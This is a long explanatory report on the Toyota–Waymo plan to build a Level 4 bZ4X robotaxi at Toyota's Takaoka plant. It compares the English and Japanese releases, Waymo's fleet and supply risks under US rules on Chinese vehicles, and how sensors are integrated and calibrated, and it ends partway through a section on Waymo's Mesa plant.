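# The Toyota bZ4X robotaxi with Waymo: the October 2026 announcement and what it takes to carry it out in Japan

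## What Toyota and Waymo announced on 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Toyota and the American self-driving company Waymo announced that Toyota will build a self-driving version of its bZ4X electric car. Toyota will both assemble the cars and install Waymo's hardware at the Takaoka plant in Toyota City, Aichi Prefecture. The companies will begin "initial operations to test and validate" the cars in Japan in 2027, and they plan to take them to the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in later years. Both companies published the same English text on their own sites (Toyota, 2026; Waymo, 2026). Toyota also published a Japanese version, which differs from the English in a few important places.

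The companies want to use these cars as robotaxis, taxis that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. Their release contains no date for the first such ride, although several news reports gave one.

### The companies, the car and the basic terms

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet keeps it in a division called Other Bets, whose losses Hong (2026) examined in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo runs a ride-hailing service in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the number of cities at 14 in early September, when Waymo started letting in riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. It admitted them gradually at first, from tens of thousands who had signed up. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the service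 did not open to everyone with the app in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio until mid-October, so a city can count as open for some weeks before the general public can ride.

Weekly rides are harder to establish. A Waymo spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch on 17 November 2026 that the service handles "over half a million trips each week". The forecasting firm FutureSearch, which collected the company's statements, found 250,000 a week in April 2025, more than 400,000 in February 2026, 500,000 in late March and no higher figure since. Alphabet gave no weekly number on its July or October earnings calls. Waymo (2026) reported that its 400,000 weekly rides took place across six metropolitan areas when it announced a $16 billion investment round in February. Since then, the list of places has grown much faster than the published total.

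*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used data from California's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, a record month. That is about 357,000 rides a week, or around 70% of the national weekly total if that total was just above half a million at the time.

Toyota has long said that its road safety goal is zero traffic accidents, and it sells a driver-assistance package called Toyota Safety Sense worldwide. Its software company, Woven by Toyota, is responsible for getting new driving technology into mass-produced cars. Woven by Toyota also tests products at Woven City, which it calls Toyota's "real-world test course for mobility" (Woven by Toyota, 2026).

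The bZ4X is a battery-electric crossover that Toyota sells in North America as the bZ. According to Pappas (2026), in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*, the production car has a 74.7 kWh battery and a range of up to 505 km, but Toyota gave no battery or range figures for the robotaxi. The pictures show a plain white car with Waymo lettering on the doors and sensors on the roof, bumpers, front wings, tailgate and rear spoiler. The companies promise ample rear legroom, automatic doors, a power liftgate and ambient lighting. Since February, Toyota has also sold the bZ4X Touring in Japan, which has a larger luggage compartment (Toyota, 2026), but the robotaxi press release names only the standard bZ4X.

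Waymo makes the Waymo Driver, a complete self-driving system of sensors, onboard computer and software, and installs it in vehicles made by other companies. *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership* (Herger, 2026) lists three vehicles that carry it now: the Jaguar I-Pace, the Ojai from Zeekr and the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

Toyota and Waymo describe the new car as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering standards body SAE. A footnote to Toyota's Japanese release, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), defines Level 4 as the system doing all the driving under limited conditions. No human acts as backup. The limited conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, include the area, roads, speed and weather in which the system may drive.

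"Level 4" is not very informative until a company states that domain. The term covers both a car that drives itself around a few suburban streets on dry days and one that can cross the whole of Tokyo in the rain. It also doesn't indicate whether the car has a safety driver, a trained person at the wheel who can take control. Companies often test Level 4 systems with one, and neither Toyota nor Waymo has written whether the 2027 cars will have one.

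### From the preliminary agreement to a car

The collaboration dates from 30 April 2025, when the companies announced a "preliminary agreement to explore a collaboration", also in a common text (Toyota, 2025; Waymo, 2025). They aimed to develop "a new autonomous vehicle platform" together and, in parallel, to look for ways to use Waymo's technology in the cars Toyota sells to private owners. Woven by Toyota would join as Toyota's "strategic enabler". The companies said the scope would keep changing as they talked.

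Automotive News Europe treated the plan for private cars as a possible change of course for Waymo, which had resisted putting its technology into driver-assistance systems. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told the publication that nobody had yet found a working business model for robotaxis, and that Waymo probably felt it needed a source of revenue large enough to cover its costs. Licensing software to Toyota, which makes millions of private cars, might have been such a source.

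Eighteen months later, the robotaxi half is the one that has progressed, and most of that progress seems recent. On 27 March 2026, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told reporters in Tokyo that his company and Toyota were still "exploring together what we can do to develop self-driving cars", according to Road to Autonomy's *Will Tokyo Be Waymo’s First Toyota Market?* (2026). By the end of October, the two companies had named a model, a factory, a first country and a year.

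Whether the bZ4X is the "new autonomous vehicle platform" of 2025 depends on what Toyota and Waymo meant by "platform". Carmakers generally use the word for the underlying structure that several models share, and in that sense the bZ4X would not qualify, because it is an existing car with additions. People who write about robotaxis also use it for any vehicle type that carries a self-driving system, as Herger does for the Jaguar and the Hyundai, and the bZ4X fits that meaning well enough. The October release does not use the word, so a purpose-built Toyota robotaxi could still follow, but the companies have not promised one.

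The companies' language on privately owned cars has, if anything, weakened. In 2025 they wrote that Waymo "will now begin to incorporate aspects of its technology" for such cars. In 2026 they wrote that they "will continue to explore the future" of the idea, and gave no model, date or level of automation. Pappas reports that they are "actively researching" ways to do it, which is slightly stronger than the announcement the report is based on.

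Woven by Toyota's role also looks smaller. In *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025), the company expected to play "a key enabling role" in the collaboration. The October release mentions it only in connection with "additional initiatives" that the partners will explore, such as using what Waymo learns on the road to protect other road users. Woven by Toyota may well be doing more than has been announced, but the companies do not mention it in connection with building or testing the robotaxi.

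If Jiji Press (2026) is right, private buyers could get a Toyota with some form of self-driving without Waymo's involvement. Jiji reports in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* that Toyota plans to start making passenger cars in 2028 with a self-driving system that uses artificial intelligence Toyota has developed itself. The joint release does not include this plan, and Jiji does not give the level of automation, which could be anything from a system that a driver must watch constantly to one that needs no driver.

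### Testing, scaling or launching

The official texts contain four descriptions of what will happen in Japan in 2027, two in English and two in Japanese (translated here). The descriptions are compatible, but they would lead a reader to expect quite different things. The right-hand column of the table gives the least the companies would have to do to fulfil each one.

| Where | Wording | Minimum that would satisfy it |
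|---|---|---|
| English subheading | "begin scaling fleet of Toyota bZ4X autonomous vehicles in Japan" | A fleet that starts to grow during 2027, from any size to any size |
| English main text | "initial operations to test and validate an autonomous Toyota bZ4X fleet" | Several cars under test somewhere in Japan |
| Japanese subheading | The bZ4X for Waymo's self-driving taxis starts running in Japan | Cars in motion, with or without passengers |
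| Japanese main text | Initial running that includes testing and validation | The same tests, with room for something more |

"Scaling" is the most ambitious of these, since a company normally enlarges a fleet after it is satisfied that the cars work. Testing, validating and scaling within one calendar year would be quick. But the line gives no number, so growth from ten cars to twenty would count as scaling. On Waymo's copy, the line appears only in the summary that search engines and link previews display, so the main text is the safer guide to what the companies intend.

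Even that sentence leaves Toyota and Waymo a lot of room. It does not specify public roads, so trials on a closed course would satisfy its wording, though hardly its intent. A few lines later, the English text refers to "safety-validated Level 4 autonomous vehicles", although validation of this type of car has not yet begun in Japan. Toyota left "safety-validated" out of the Japanese text.

The English and Japanese descriptions of the service also differ. In English, the partnership is "a major milestone in the expansion of Japan's first fully autonomous ride-hailing service", which sounds as if the service already exists. The Japanese wording is more modest, describing a big step towards making such a service a reality, and doesn't commit the companies to an opening date. It is also looser about testing, because "including" testing allows for passenger rides in 2027, whereas in the English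 version testing is the whole purpose of the first operations.

Both versions limit "first" to services that use mass-produced cars made in Japan. The claim would still be true if another operator, or Waymo itself, opened a service earlier with imported cars.

The English text uses the word "planned" for the markets after Japan. According to the Japanese text, the cars will arrive in the United Kingdom and elsewhere one after another over several years. Neither text gives a year for any of these countries.

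News reports described the plan differently. Moon (2026) put the tests in the headline, *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, and Furlong (2026) wrote in *Waymo Is Turning Toyota's Electric SUV Into A Driverless Robotaxi* that the cars would be "validated and tested" in 2027. But Jiji Press reported that Toyota would launch "the first driverless taxis in Japan in 2027". That mistakes a test for a launch and omits the condition attached to "first". The mistake is understandable because the Japanese subheading refers to taxis that start running in 2027.

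News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, a summary of a television report, describes Toyota as the operator, whereas in the release the ride-hailing service is Waymo's. The article also cites Toyota as saying that service will start during 2027, but adds that the companies have not yet decided where the cars will run.

Toyota may have told reporters more than it put in writing. *Toyota, Waymo to start driverless taxi operations in Japan* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a longer version of the Jiji story, includes a comment from Toyota executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima that the work with Waymo will significantly advance technological development. That comment is not in the release, so he probably spoke to the press separately. Still, a passenger service in 2027 is a much larger promise than a test, and the companies would probably have put it in writing if they intended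 it.

Herger says the bZ4X will operate as a robotaxi fleet in Tokyo by 2027, but the joint release names no city. Some of the confusion may come from Waymo's separate plan to carry passengers in Tokyo that year with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO, described in *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. The release does not connect the bZ4X with that service.

### What the companies left out

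Most of what an outsider would need in order to judge the size of the project is missing from the release:

- How many cars Toyota will build. The phrase "high-volume" is no help, because it describes the bZ4X as a mass-produced model and says nothing of how many Waymo will take.
- What each car will cost, and who pays for the self-driving hardware.
- Who will own the cars. Toyota could sell them to Waymo, lease them or keep them, and a third company could run the fleet.
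- The city, and with it the operational design domain. According to News On Japan, the companies will consider the first service areas and operating conditions in the coming months.
- The date on which passengers can first ride, and whether they will pay from the start.
- When Takaoka will begin production. The companies have shown a car in photographs and a video, but they have not said whether it came off the line there, or whether the first test cars will.
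- Whether a final contract exists. The release builds on the "preliminary agreement" of 2025 and announces a "next phase", without mentioning a definitive agreement to replace it. Nor does it describe the arrangement as exclusive, and Toyota has another bZ4X robotaxi programme with the Chinese company Pony.ai.

In the release, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says its cars are "up to 20x safer" than human drivers for serious crash injuries in the areas where it already operates.

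The three official versions of the announcement, Toyota's in English and Japanese and Waymo's in English, also give no model year for the car. They mention 2027 only as the year in which operations begin. The label "2027 bZ4X" may come from American listings, since Furlong's article links the bZ to a page for the 2027 model sold in the United States. This is a guess, and a US model year would not identify the car that Toyota will build for Waymo in Japan.

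## Choosing the car: why Waymo is adding the Toyota bZ4X

Waymo does not make cars. Carmakers supply the base vehicle, which is the car before the self-driving hardware is fitted. At the Tokyo press event in March 2026, Panigrahi emphasized that Waymo's main work is the Waymo Driver and said that collaborating with carmakers around the world was important, according to Road to Autonomy. A good base vehicle for a robotaxi differs in several ways from a good family car, and Toyota has published enough information to check the bZ4X for only some of these differences.

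Most of the detailed figures that Toyota released in 2026 describe the bZ4X Touring, a longer version that Subaru builds at its Yajima plant. The robotaxi is the standard car from Takaoka, so these figures are only a guide to it.

### What a robotaxi needs from its base vehicle

If the power steering or brake assist fails in a private car, the driver can still steer and stop by using more force. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so it needs redundancy, which means a second, independent system for steering, braking and power that takes over if the first fails. Toyota and Waymo have not described any redundancy in the robotaxi. The Touring already has remote-control parking and driver assistance that brakes and steers for curves and for vehicles ahead, so a computer can operate its main controls. But those features rely on a person to step in if they fail, and they don't show that the car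 has a second steering motor or a backup power supply. This is the most important unknown about the bZ4X, because redundancy would be much harder to add than legroom lights or a powered door.

The battery that moves the car also powers the sensors and computer. Waymo's newest hardware, the sixth generation, has 13 cameras, four lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and six radars, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go* (2026). The companies have not published how much power the equipment will draw in the bZ4X. If we assume it draws one kilowatt, it would use 16 kWh over a 16-hour day, or about a fifth of the production car's 74.7 kWh battery. Based on that car's reported range of 505 km, the same energy could move it about 108 km.

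Toyota gives a much longer range of 734 km for the front-wheel-drive Touring. Different test procedures probably account for most of the gap. A robotaxi that spent the day in traffic with the air conditioning on would get less range than either figure, and its sensors would disturb the smooth shape that Toyota credits for part of the Touring's range.

Charging speed matters because a taxi earns nothing while it is plugged in. Toyota says the Touring can charge from about 10% to 80% in approximately 28 minutes on a 150 kW charger, even at −10°C. That adds around 52 kWh at an average of 112 kW, and the stop would fit into a quiet hour between the morning and evening peaks. The Zeekr-built Ojai, which Waymo already runs, has a larger 93 kWh battery and an 800-volt system, according to Gadget Review's *Meet Ojai, Waymo’s New Chinese-Made Robotaxi*. Toyota's charger figures (150 kW at 350 amps)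 imply roughly 430 volts for the Touring. A higher voltage delivers more power at the same current, so the Ojai should charge faster if the charger supports it.

The Toyota has a charging advantage in Japan. Toyota's charging service there mainly uses CHAdeMO, the Japanese fast-charging standard, and its members can also use a national network of about 27,000 connectors. Waymo would probably charge most of its cars at its own depots, but public chargers are a useful backup.

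The bZ4X's biggest disadvantage against the Ojai is in getting passengers in and out. Zeekr designed the Ojai as a robotaxi, with a flat floor, a low step and wide doors on both sides, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders*. The bZ4X is a conventional crossover to which the companies promise to add comforts. In the Touring, the hips of front and rear passengers are a metre apart and rear passengers have 113 mm of space above their heads, which is comfortable enough for a taxi.

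Automatic doors are useful on a robotaxi because the car cannot leave with a door open and has no driver to get out and shut it. Japanese passengers are also used to taxi drivers opening the rear door for them from the front seat. Toyota has not specified which of the robotaxi's doors are automatic, how many passengers it will carry, or whether someone could board in a wheelchair.

Right-hand drive is the easiest requirement to meet because Toyota already sells the bZ4X in Japan and Britain, where traffic keeps to the left, and doesn't need to design a new version. The position of the steering wheel still matters in a car that drives itself, since safety drivers need the wheel during tests and staff need it to move a stranded car. Waymo's Ojai also has a steering wheel, although the original prototype had none. CleanTechnica attributes the wheel to American regulations.

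The last requirement is steady supply, where Toyota looks strong. In August 2025 it set up its first dedicated line for battery-electric cars in Japan by converting one of Takaoka's two assembly lines and moving that line's Corollas to other plants. As of that December, the line made only the new bZ4X, though the plant expected to add other electric models (Toyota Times, *A Workplace for All*, 2025). A line whose cars go mostly to private buyers can keep running when robotaxi orders fall. But Waymo would be a small customer, at least at first, and Toyota could redesign or drop the bZ4X for reasons unrelated to robotaxis.

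### Waymo's vehicles so far

Toyota is in a sense returning to the project. Google's engineers began with modified Toyota Priuses and then moved to the Lexus RX 450h, from Toyota's luxury brand. The table starts with the Chrysler Pacifica, which came later.

| Vehicle | Maker and place of manufacture | Waymo hardware | Number in service | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler Pacifica | Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis; Windsor, Canada | Fourth generation | None | Retired in 2023 |
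| Jaguar I-Pace | Jaguar Land Rover, with Magna as contract builder; Graz, Austria | Fifth generation | About 3,700 in August 2026 | In service, but out of production |
| Ojai | Zeekr, a Geely brand; Ningbo, China, with final assembly in Mesa, Arizona | Sixth generation | Perhaps 800 in November 2026 (estimate explained below) | In service since May 2026 |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Hyundai; Georgia, United States | Sixth generation | None in September 2026 | In testing in September 2026 |
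| Toyota bZ4X | Toyota; Takaoka, Japan | Not announced | None | Tests due in Japan in 2027 |

Most of Waymo's roughly 670 driverless vehicles in 2024 were Jaguar I-Paces, and it had already retired the Pacifica minivan, according to a news article that techyes carried. Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets* reported that Jaguar discontinued the I-Pace that same year and that Waymo received its last ones in 2025. Waymo can therefore repair its large I-Pace fleet but not enlarge it. It still sends these cars to new places, including Tampa in September, and has been testing them in Tokyo since 2025, but it needs a model that is still in production to build an international business.

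The Ojai, designed from the start as a robotaxi, was meant to take over. Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, and the first selected riders got in more than four years later, on 28 May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Toyota and Waymo are trying to move faster by starting with a car that is already in production, though one drawback is its higher floor.

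Waymo does not publish the number of Ojais in service, but two other figures allow an estimate. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put Waymo's driverless fleet at 4,488 in November. In August, *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, counted about 3,700 I-Paces. If the number of I-Paces has hardly changed since then, the remaining 800 or so vehicles are Ojais.

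This is far fewer than Waymo has imported. 凤凰网 cited a Forbes count of more than 3,200 Zeekrs imported since 2024, over 2,600 of them in 2026, and reported that nearly 1,000 Ojais were waiting at the Arizona plant in mid-August. The research firm MoffettNathanson expected total imports to reach 5,000 by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026). So at most about a quarter of the imported cars seem to be in service. The rest could be waiting for hardware or for cities to open, or Waymo could be stockpiling them ahead of new trade restrictions, and the published numbers are consistent with any of these explanations.

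The companies have not said which generation of hardware the bZ4X will carry. It is most likely the sixth, because Waymo designed that one to move between vehicles. Satish Jeyachandran, a Waymo engineering vice president, told Gadget Review that it is meant for "long-term growth across multiple vehicle platforms". Once test cars are on the road, anyone can check by counting the sensors in clear photographs. The sixth generation has 23 cameras, lidars and radars in all. 凤凰网 reports that this is 42% fewer sensors than before, which implies about 40 on the fifth.

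### The American rule on connected vehicles

Almost every new car is a connected vehicle, meaning that it exchanges data with the outside world, for example over a mobile network. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in such vehicles. American officials worry that this technology could collect data on drivers and places, or let someone control a car from abroad.

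The rule took effect on 17 March 2025, but its main bans begin later, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). Restrictions on software, including automated-driving software, start with model year 2027, and those on connectivity hardware generally start with model year 2030. American carmakers often start selling a model year well before that calendar year begins, so the software ban already affects cars in showrooms.

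Waymo argues that the Ojai complies because the car Zeekr supplies has no connectivity. Zeekr removes the Chinese connectivity hardware and sensors before shipping, and Waymo installs its own computer, sensors and communications in Mesa with the supplier Magna. Days after the department finalized the rule, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said the company had filed comments supporting the rule and did not expect it to affect Waymo's use of the Zeekr, according to techyes' *Waymo says its China-made, next-gen vehicle platform is still a go*.

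At a Senate hearing in 2026, Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, suggested that Waymo was using a "backdoor" around the rule. Waymo's witness, Mauricio Peña, answered that the Zeekrs have "no connectivity" and that Waymo installs all the autonomous systems in the United States, as CarScoops reported. If Peña is right, Waymo has the stronger argument, because the rule covers technology inside the car, while Moreno's real objection seems to be that the car comes from China.

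Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, have a bill, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, that would ban Chinese-made connected vehicles even if all their software were American. Carmakers welcomed it in May but wanted to work on the details, according to *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (IANS, 2026). In July, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted substantial revisions before the bill could become law.

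In early December the sponsors reached a deal in principle with their House counterparts, John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, which they announced in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The House may take up the bill in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it before it became law.

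EconoTimes has described the latest House text in some detail:

- From 1 January 2027, it would forbid the businesses it covers to make, import or sell vehicles "primarily designed or manufactured" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by a "foreign entity of concern".
- The software ban would start with model year 2027 and the hardware ban on 1 January 2030. The hardware list includes cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules and some of the electronics in electric-car batteries.
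- Fines would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.
- The restrictions would lapse after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required them.

The Ojai would probably fall under this ban. Waymo could argue that a car finished in Arizona with American electronics is not "primarily" Chinese, but Zeekr makes the body, the battery and the cabin. New imports would probably have to stop. The Ojais already on the road might be safe, since the ban as EconoTimes describes it covers making, importing and selling vehicles but does not mention operating them. The cars waiting in Mesa are at more risk, because a regulator might treat fitting them with Waymo's hardware after 1 January as manufacturing.

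A Waymo spokesperson told Axios in September that the company supported "the broader aims" of the bill's authors and intended to comply with the protections in the House and Senate bills. The spokesperson did not explain how Waymo would do that with thousands of Zeekrs on order.

### Whether the rule explains the choice of Toyota

In the October release, Dmitri Dolgov attributed the choice of Toyota to respect for the "legendary safety, reliability, and quality of their vehicles". Neither company mentioned trade rules or security of supply, and Waymo has not linked its new Japanese supplier to the threat facing its Chinese one, though the connection would be natural to make. Companies seldom criticize one partner while announcing another, so their silence is weak evidence that these concerns played no part.

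Outside commentators have offered sensible but speculative interpretations of Waymo's choice of cars. Axios suggested that a ban could make the Georgia-built Ioniq 5 Waymo's next American taxi. Road to Autonomy listed three things Toyota could offer in Tokyo: volume production with close integration of hardware and software, a domestic company's standing with regulators and the public, and enough factory capacity to supply Waymo worldwide. An April episode of its podcast was titled "Waymo Needs Another OEM and Q4 Might Be Too Late" (an OEM is a carmaker).

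The trade explanation also has a problem, because the American rule applies to cars in the United States, while Toyota and Waymo have named Japan and the United Kingdom as the first places for the bZ4X. A ban on the Ojai could leave Waymo short of cars in the United States, but bZ4Xs in Japan or the United Kingdom would not fix that. A ban might even weaken the case for using the bZ4X abroad, since Axios raised the possibility that Waymo would send future Zeekrs to overseas markets instead. The bZ4X could help in the United States if Waymo later brought it there, but the companies have not announced that.

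The end of I-Pace production is a better explanation than American politics. Waymo wants to open in countries that drive on the left, and the I-Pace is the only car it has used in Tokyo so far. It could have chosen the Ojai for those countries, so it presumably also mattered that Toyota has dealers, mechanics and parts across Japan, and that passengers there know its cars. The preliminary agreement dates from April 2025, before Moreno and Slotkin introduced their bill, although the Commerce Department had already issued its rule. American politics may have made a second and third supplier more attractive without determining which company Waymo approached.

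### Several carmakers or one

Waymo's history is the best argument for having several suppliers. Waymo has retired the Pacifica from its fleet, Jaguar has stopped making the I-Pace, and Congress may soon cut off Waymo's supply of a third vehicle. A company with one supplier would have to stop growing each time it lost a vehicle. Having several suppliers also lets Waymo choose a car that suits each country and gives it some bargaining power over price.

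A second carmaker protects Waymo if a battery or a brake part fails on one model, but not against faults in the Waymo Driver, the system that drives both its Jaguars and its Ojais. Waymo's November recalls covered its entire fleet, according to Rivers, because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which are faults in that shared system.

Waymo also has to repeat work for every model it adds. Engineers have to place the sensors where the bodywork does not block their view, calibrate them, and adapt the software to how the new car brakes, turns and behaves on a wet road. Waymo then needs evidence that the combination is safe, which it cannot simply carry over from the Jaguar. It also needs separate stocks of windscreens, bumpers and suspension parts, mechanics trained on each model, and instructions for firefighters who may have to cut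 the car open. Because the I-Pace is discontinued, Waymo must keep finding parts for it for as long as it runs that fleet.

The modular sixth-generation hardware should reduce the engineering work, but it cannot do much about the cost of spare parts. Waymo can limit that cost by using one model in each city, and it has sometimes done so. Denver and San Diego opened in September with only Ojais, while Tampa got only Jaguars. Waymo has not said that it did this to limit costs, and it runs both models in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

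The bZ4X would suit the same approach if Waymo used it as the main car in Japan and Britain and kept the Ojai and the Ioniq 5 for the United States. Road to Autonomy expects roughly this in Tokyo, where Waymo would start with I-Paces and gradually replace them with Toyotas. Herger mentions speculation that Waymo will use a BMW in Munich. If it does, Waymo would be moving towards a local carmaker for each large market, and it would need enough cars in each market to justify separate engineering and testing.

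## Building the robotaxi at the Takaoka plant

Carmakers have so far built Waymo's base vehicles, and Waymo has then arranged the integration, usually at a different site. Integration means installing, wiring, calibrating and testing the self-driving hardware. Toyota plans to do both jobs at Takaoka. The plant has made cars since 1966, but Waymo's hardware would be new to it, so delays are more likely in integration than in assembling the bZ4X.

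### What Toyota has to add

Waymo's sixth-generation hardware has cameras, lidars, radars and external microphones. According to Waymo (2024), the sensors have overlapping views all around the vehicle and a range of up to 500 metres.

| Sensor | Number | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13 | Colour, shape and text, such as traffic lights and signs | Dirt, glare and darkness; judges distance only indirectly |
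| Lidar | 4 | Distance and three-dimensional shape, using laser light | Cannot read colours; heavy spray and very shiny signs can distort the result |
| Radar | 6 | Distance, speed and size, using radio waves | Less fine detail |
| Microphone | Several | Sirens and railway crossings, and the direction of the sound | Wind noise |

The sensors overlap because each does something well that the others do badly. On a dark, wet road, a cyclist may be only a smudge in a camera image, but lidar can measure the cyclist's distance and outline, and radar can measure their speed through the spray. In its February account of the hardware, Waymo (2026) also describes short-range lidars that cover the same areas as the cameras, so that the software can accurately measure the distance to objects in the image. An error of a few centimetres matters when the car is passing someone's open door.

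Lidar and radar cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, so a camera's only backup for this task is another camera.

Waymo says the new system has 13 cameras, but InsideEVs' *Waymo’s Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time* gives 16. Waymo's figure is probably right. According to 9to5Google's *Waymo’s 6th-generation hardware has a ‘significantly reduced cost’*, the Jaguar's fifth-generation system had 29 cameras, and Waymo says the new one has less than half as many, which is too few for 16 to be correct.

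Waymo was able to use fewer cameras partly because of a 17-megapixel imager. If all 13 cameras use it and take ten pictures a second (an assumed rate), they produce about 2.2 billion pixels a second. In August, Waymo (2026) introduced a custom chip that processes and combines this raw data before it reaches the rest of the computer. The sixth-generation computer gets much of its computing power from two such chips, which can perform more than 1,000 trillion calculations a second, according to SiliconANGLE. Waymo needs that speed because the car keeps moving while the computer works, covering 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second at 60 km/h.

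Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) reports that the computer sits in the luggage compartment and runs off the car's battery. But in 2024, 9to5Google described the luggage compartment as the computer's previous location, so Waymo may put it in different places in different models. In the bZ4X, its location would affect how much luggage fits in the back.

Almost all the electricity the equipment uses turns into heat. The one kilowatt assumed earlier for the sensors and computer is about the output of a small electric heater, and in a Japanese August the car has to get rid of that heat while also keeping passengers cool. Toyota and Waymo have not described the cooling or the sensor cleaning in the bZ4X, although Waymo builds cleaning systems into its sixth-generation cameras to clear off rain, grime and ice. If these systems use washer fluid, Toyota will have to find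 room for a tank, pumps and hoses.

To control the car, the computer also needs a digital connection to Toyota's steering, brakes and motor, and a separate path to the backup systems in case the main one fails. This is the hardest part to add to a finished car because it involves the carmaker's own components and safety software, so Waymo works with carmakers to make their base vehicles "Waymo Driver ready" before its own hardware goes in. Hyundai adds redundant hardware and power doors to the Ioniq 5, according to InsideEVs. Toyota will presumably do something similar, but so far it has mentioned only the doors.

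The companies have not said which generation of Waymo's hardware the bZ4X will use. Judging by its past pace, Waymo is unlikely to have anything newer than the sixth ready by 2027. It introduced the fifth generation in March 2020 and the sixth in August 2024, then started driverless operations with the sixth 18 months later, in February 2026. It was already discussing future models with Toyota at that time, according to *Waymo’s next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers*. Waymo may still move the sensors to suit the Toyota's body.

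### Integration, step by step

Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) only outlines the work at Waymo's own plant. Workers install the Waymo Driver, then validate and commission it before the car carries riders. The more detailed steps below follow general engineering practice, and Toyota and Waymo may combine or reorder some of them.

Workers start by mounting the brackets and sensors. A badly placed sensor can block the view of the one next to it, and Waymo (2020) described arranging the fifth-generation housings to avoid this. Typical faults are a slightly crooked bracket or a roof seal that lets in water. Tools that record how tightly each bolt has been turned catch some of these faults, and a water-spray test catches leaks.

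The next step is to wire power and data connections to each of the 23 cameras, lidars and radars, and to the microphones. If someone swaps two cables, the computer may treat the left camera as the right one. Staff can find this mistake quickly by checking each sensor's serial number against its position. A half-inserted connector is worse because it may work in the factory and fail on the first rough road. The best way to find one is to shake the car on a test rig or drive it over bumps while recording every signal.

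Technicians then load the software. The likely faults are an old version on one component or a settings file for the wrong vehicle. A computer that used a Jaguar's settings to brake a Toyota would miscalculate the car's stopping distance. These errors are the easiest to catch because a program can compare every file with an approved list.

Calibration, the most delicate step, establishes exactly where each sensor is and which way it points, so that the computer can combine their measurements. Engineers describe each sensor's position with three numbers and its angle with three more, which makes 138 numbers for 23 sensors. To place a lidar point *p* in a camera's picture, the software first calculates *p′ = Rp + t*, where *R* is the rotation between the two sensors and *t* is the distance and direction from one to the other. It then uses the lens measurements to find the matching pixel.

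In a typical calibration bay, the car stands at a marked spot, surrounded by patterned targets whose positions are known. All the sensors measure the targets, and software adjusts the calibration values until the measurements agree as closely as possible. If the remaining disagreement is too large, the car fails.

The position error caused by a misaligned sensor grows with distance. If the sensor is misaligned by an angle *θ*, an object at distance *d* appears *d* × tan *θ* too far to one side. An error of a tenth of a degree shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian 100 metres away by 17 cm, which is probably tolerable. An error of one degree shifts it by 1.75 metres, enough to make someone standing on the pavement appear to be in the road. Timing errors have a similar effect. If the camera's clock is ten milliseconds behind the lidar's, a car travelling at 60 km/h moves 17 cm between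 two measurements that the software treats as simultaneous.

The calibration bay can be faulty. If someone bumps a target and nobody notices, the sensors on every car calibrated that day may give consistent but wrong readings. Staff can guard against this by regularly measuring a reference car whose correct values they know, and by driving finished cars past objects outside the bay.

End-of-line tests check the whole car. Staff command the steering and brakes through the computer, open and shut the doors, and cut the main power supply to see whether the backup takes over. The backup test is particularly important because a faulty backup doesn't affect normal driving, so the fault could otherwise go unnoticed until the main supply failed.

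The last step is releasing the car to the fleet. In Arizona, cars for Waymo's Phoenix fleet drive themselves out of the plant and can pick up passengers less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities can start carrying passengers within hours of reaching their depot. Waymo already had a driverless service in Phoenix, but the first cars from Takaoka will be test vehicles of a new model in a country where it has yet to open a service, so a fast release would save very little time in 2027.

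### What Waymo does in Mesa

The integration plant that Waymo runs with Magna in Mesa, near Phoenix, covers 239,000 square feet (about 22,000 square metres). Its first job was to equip thousands of Jaguar I-Paces, and it now equips Ojais as well.

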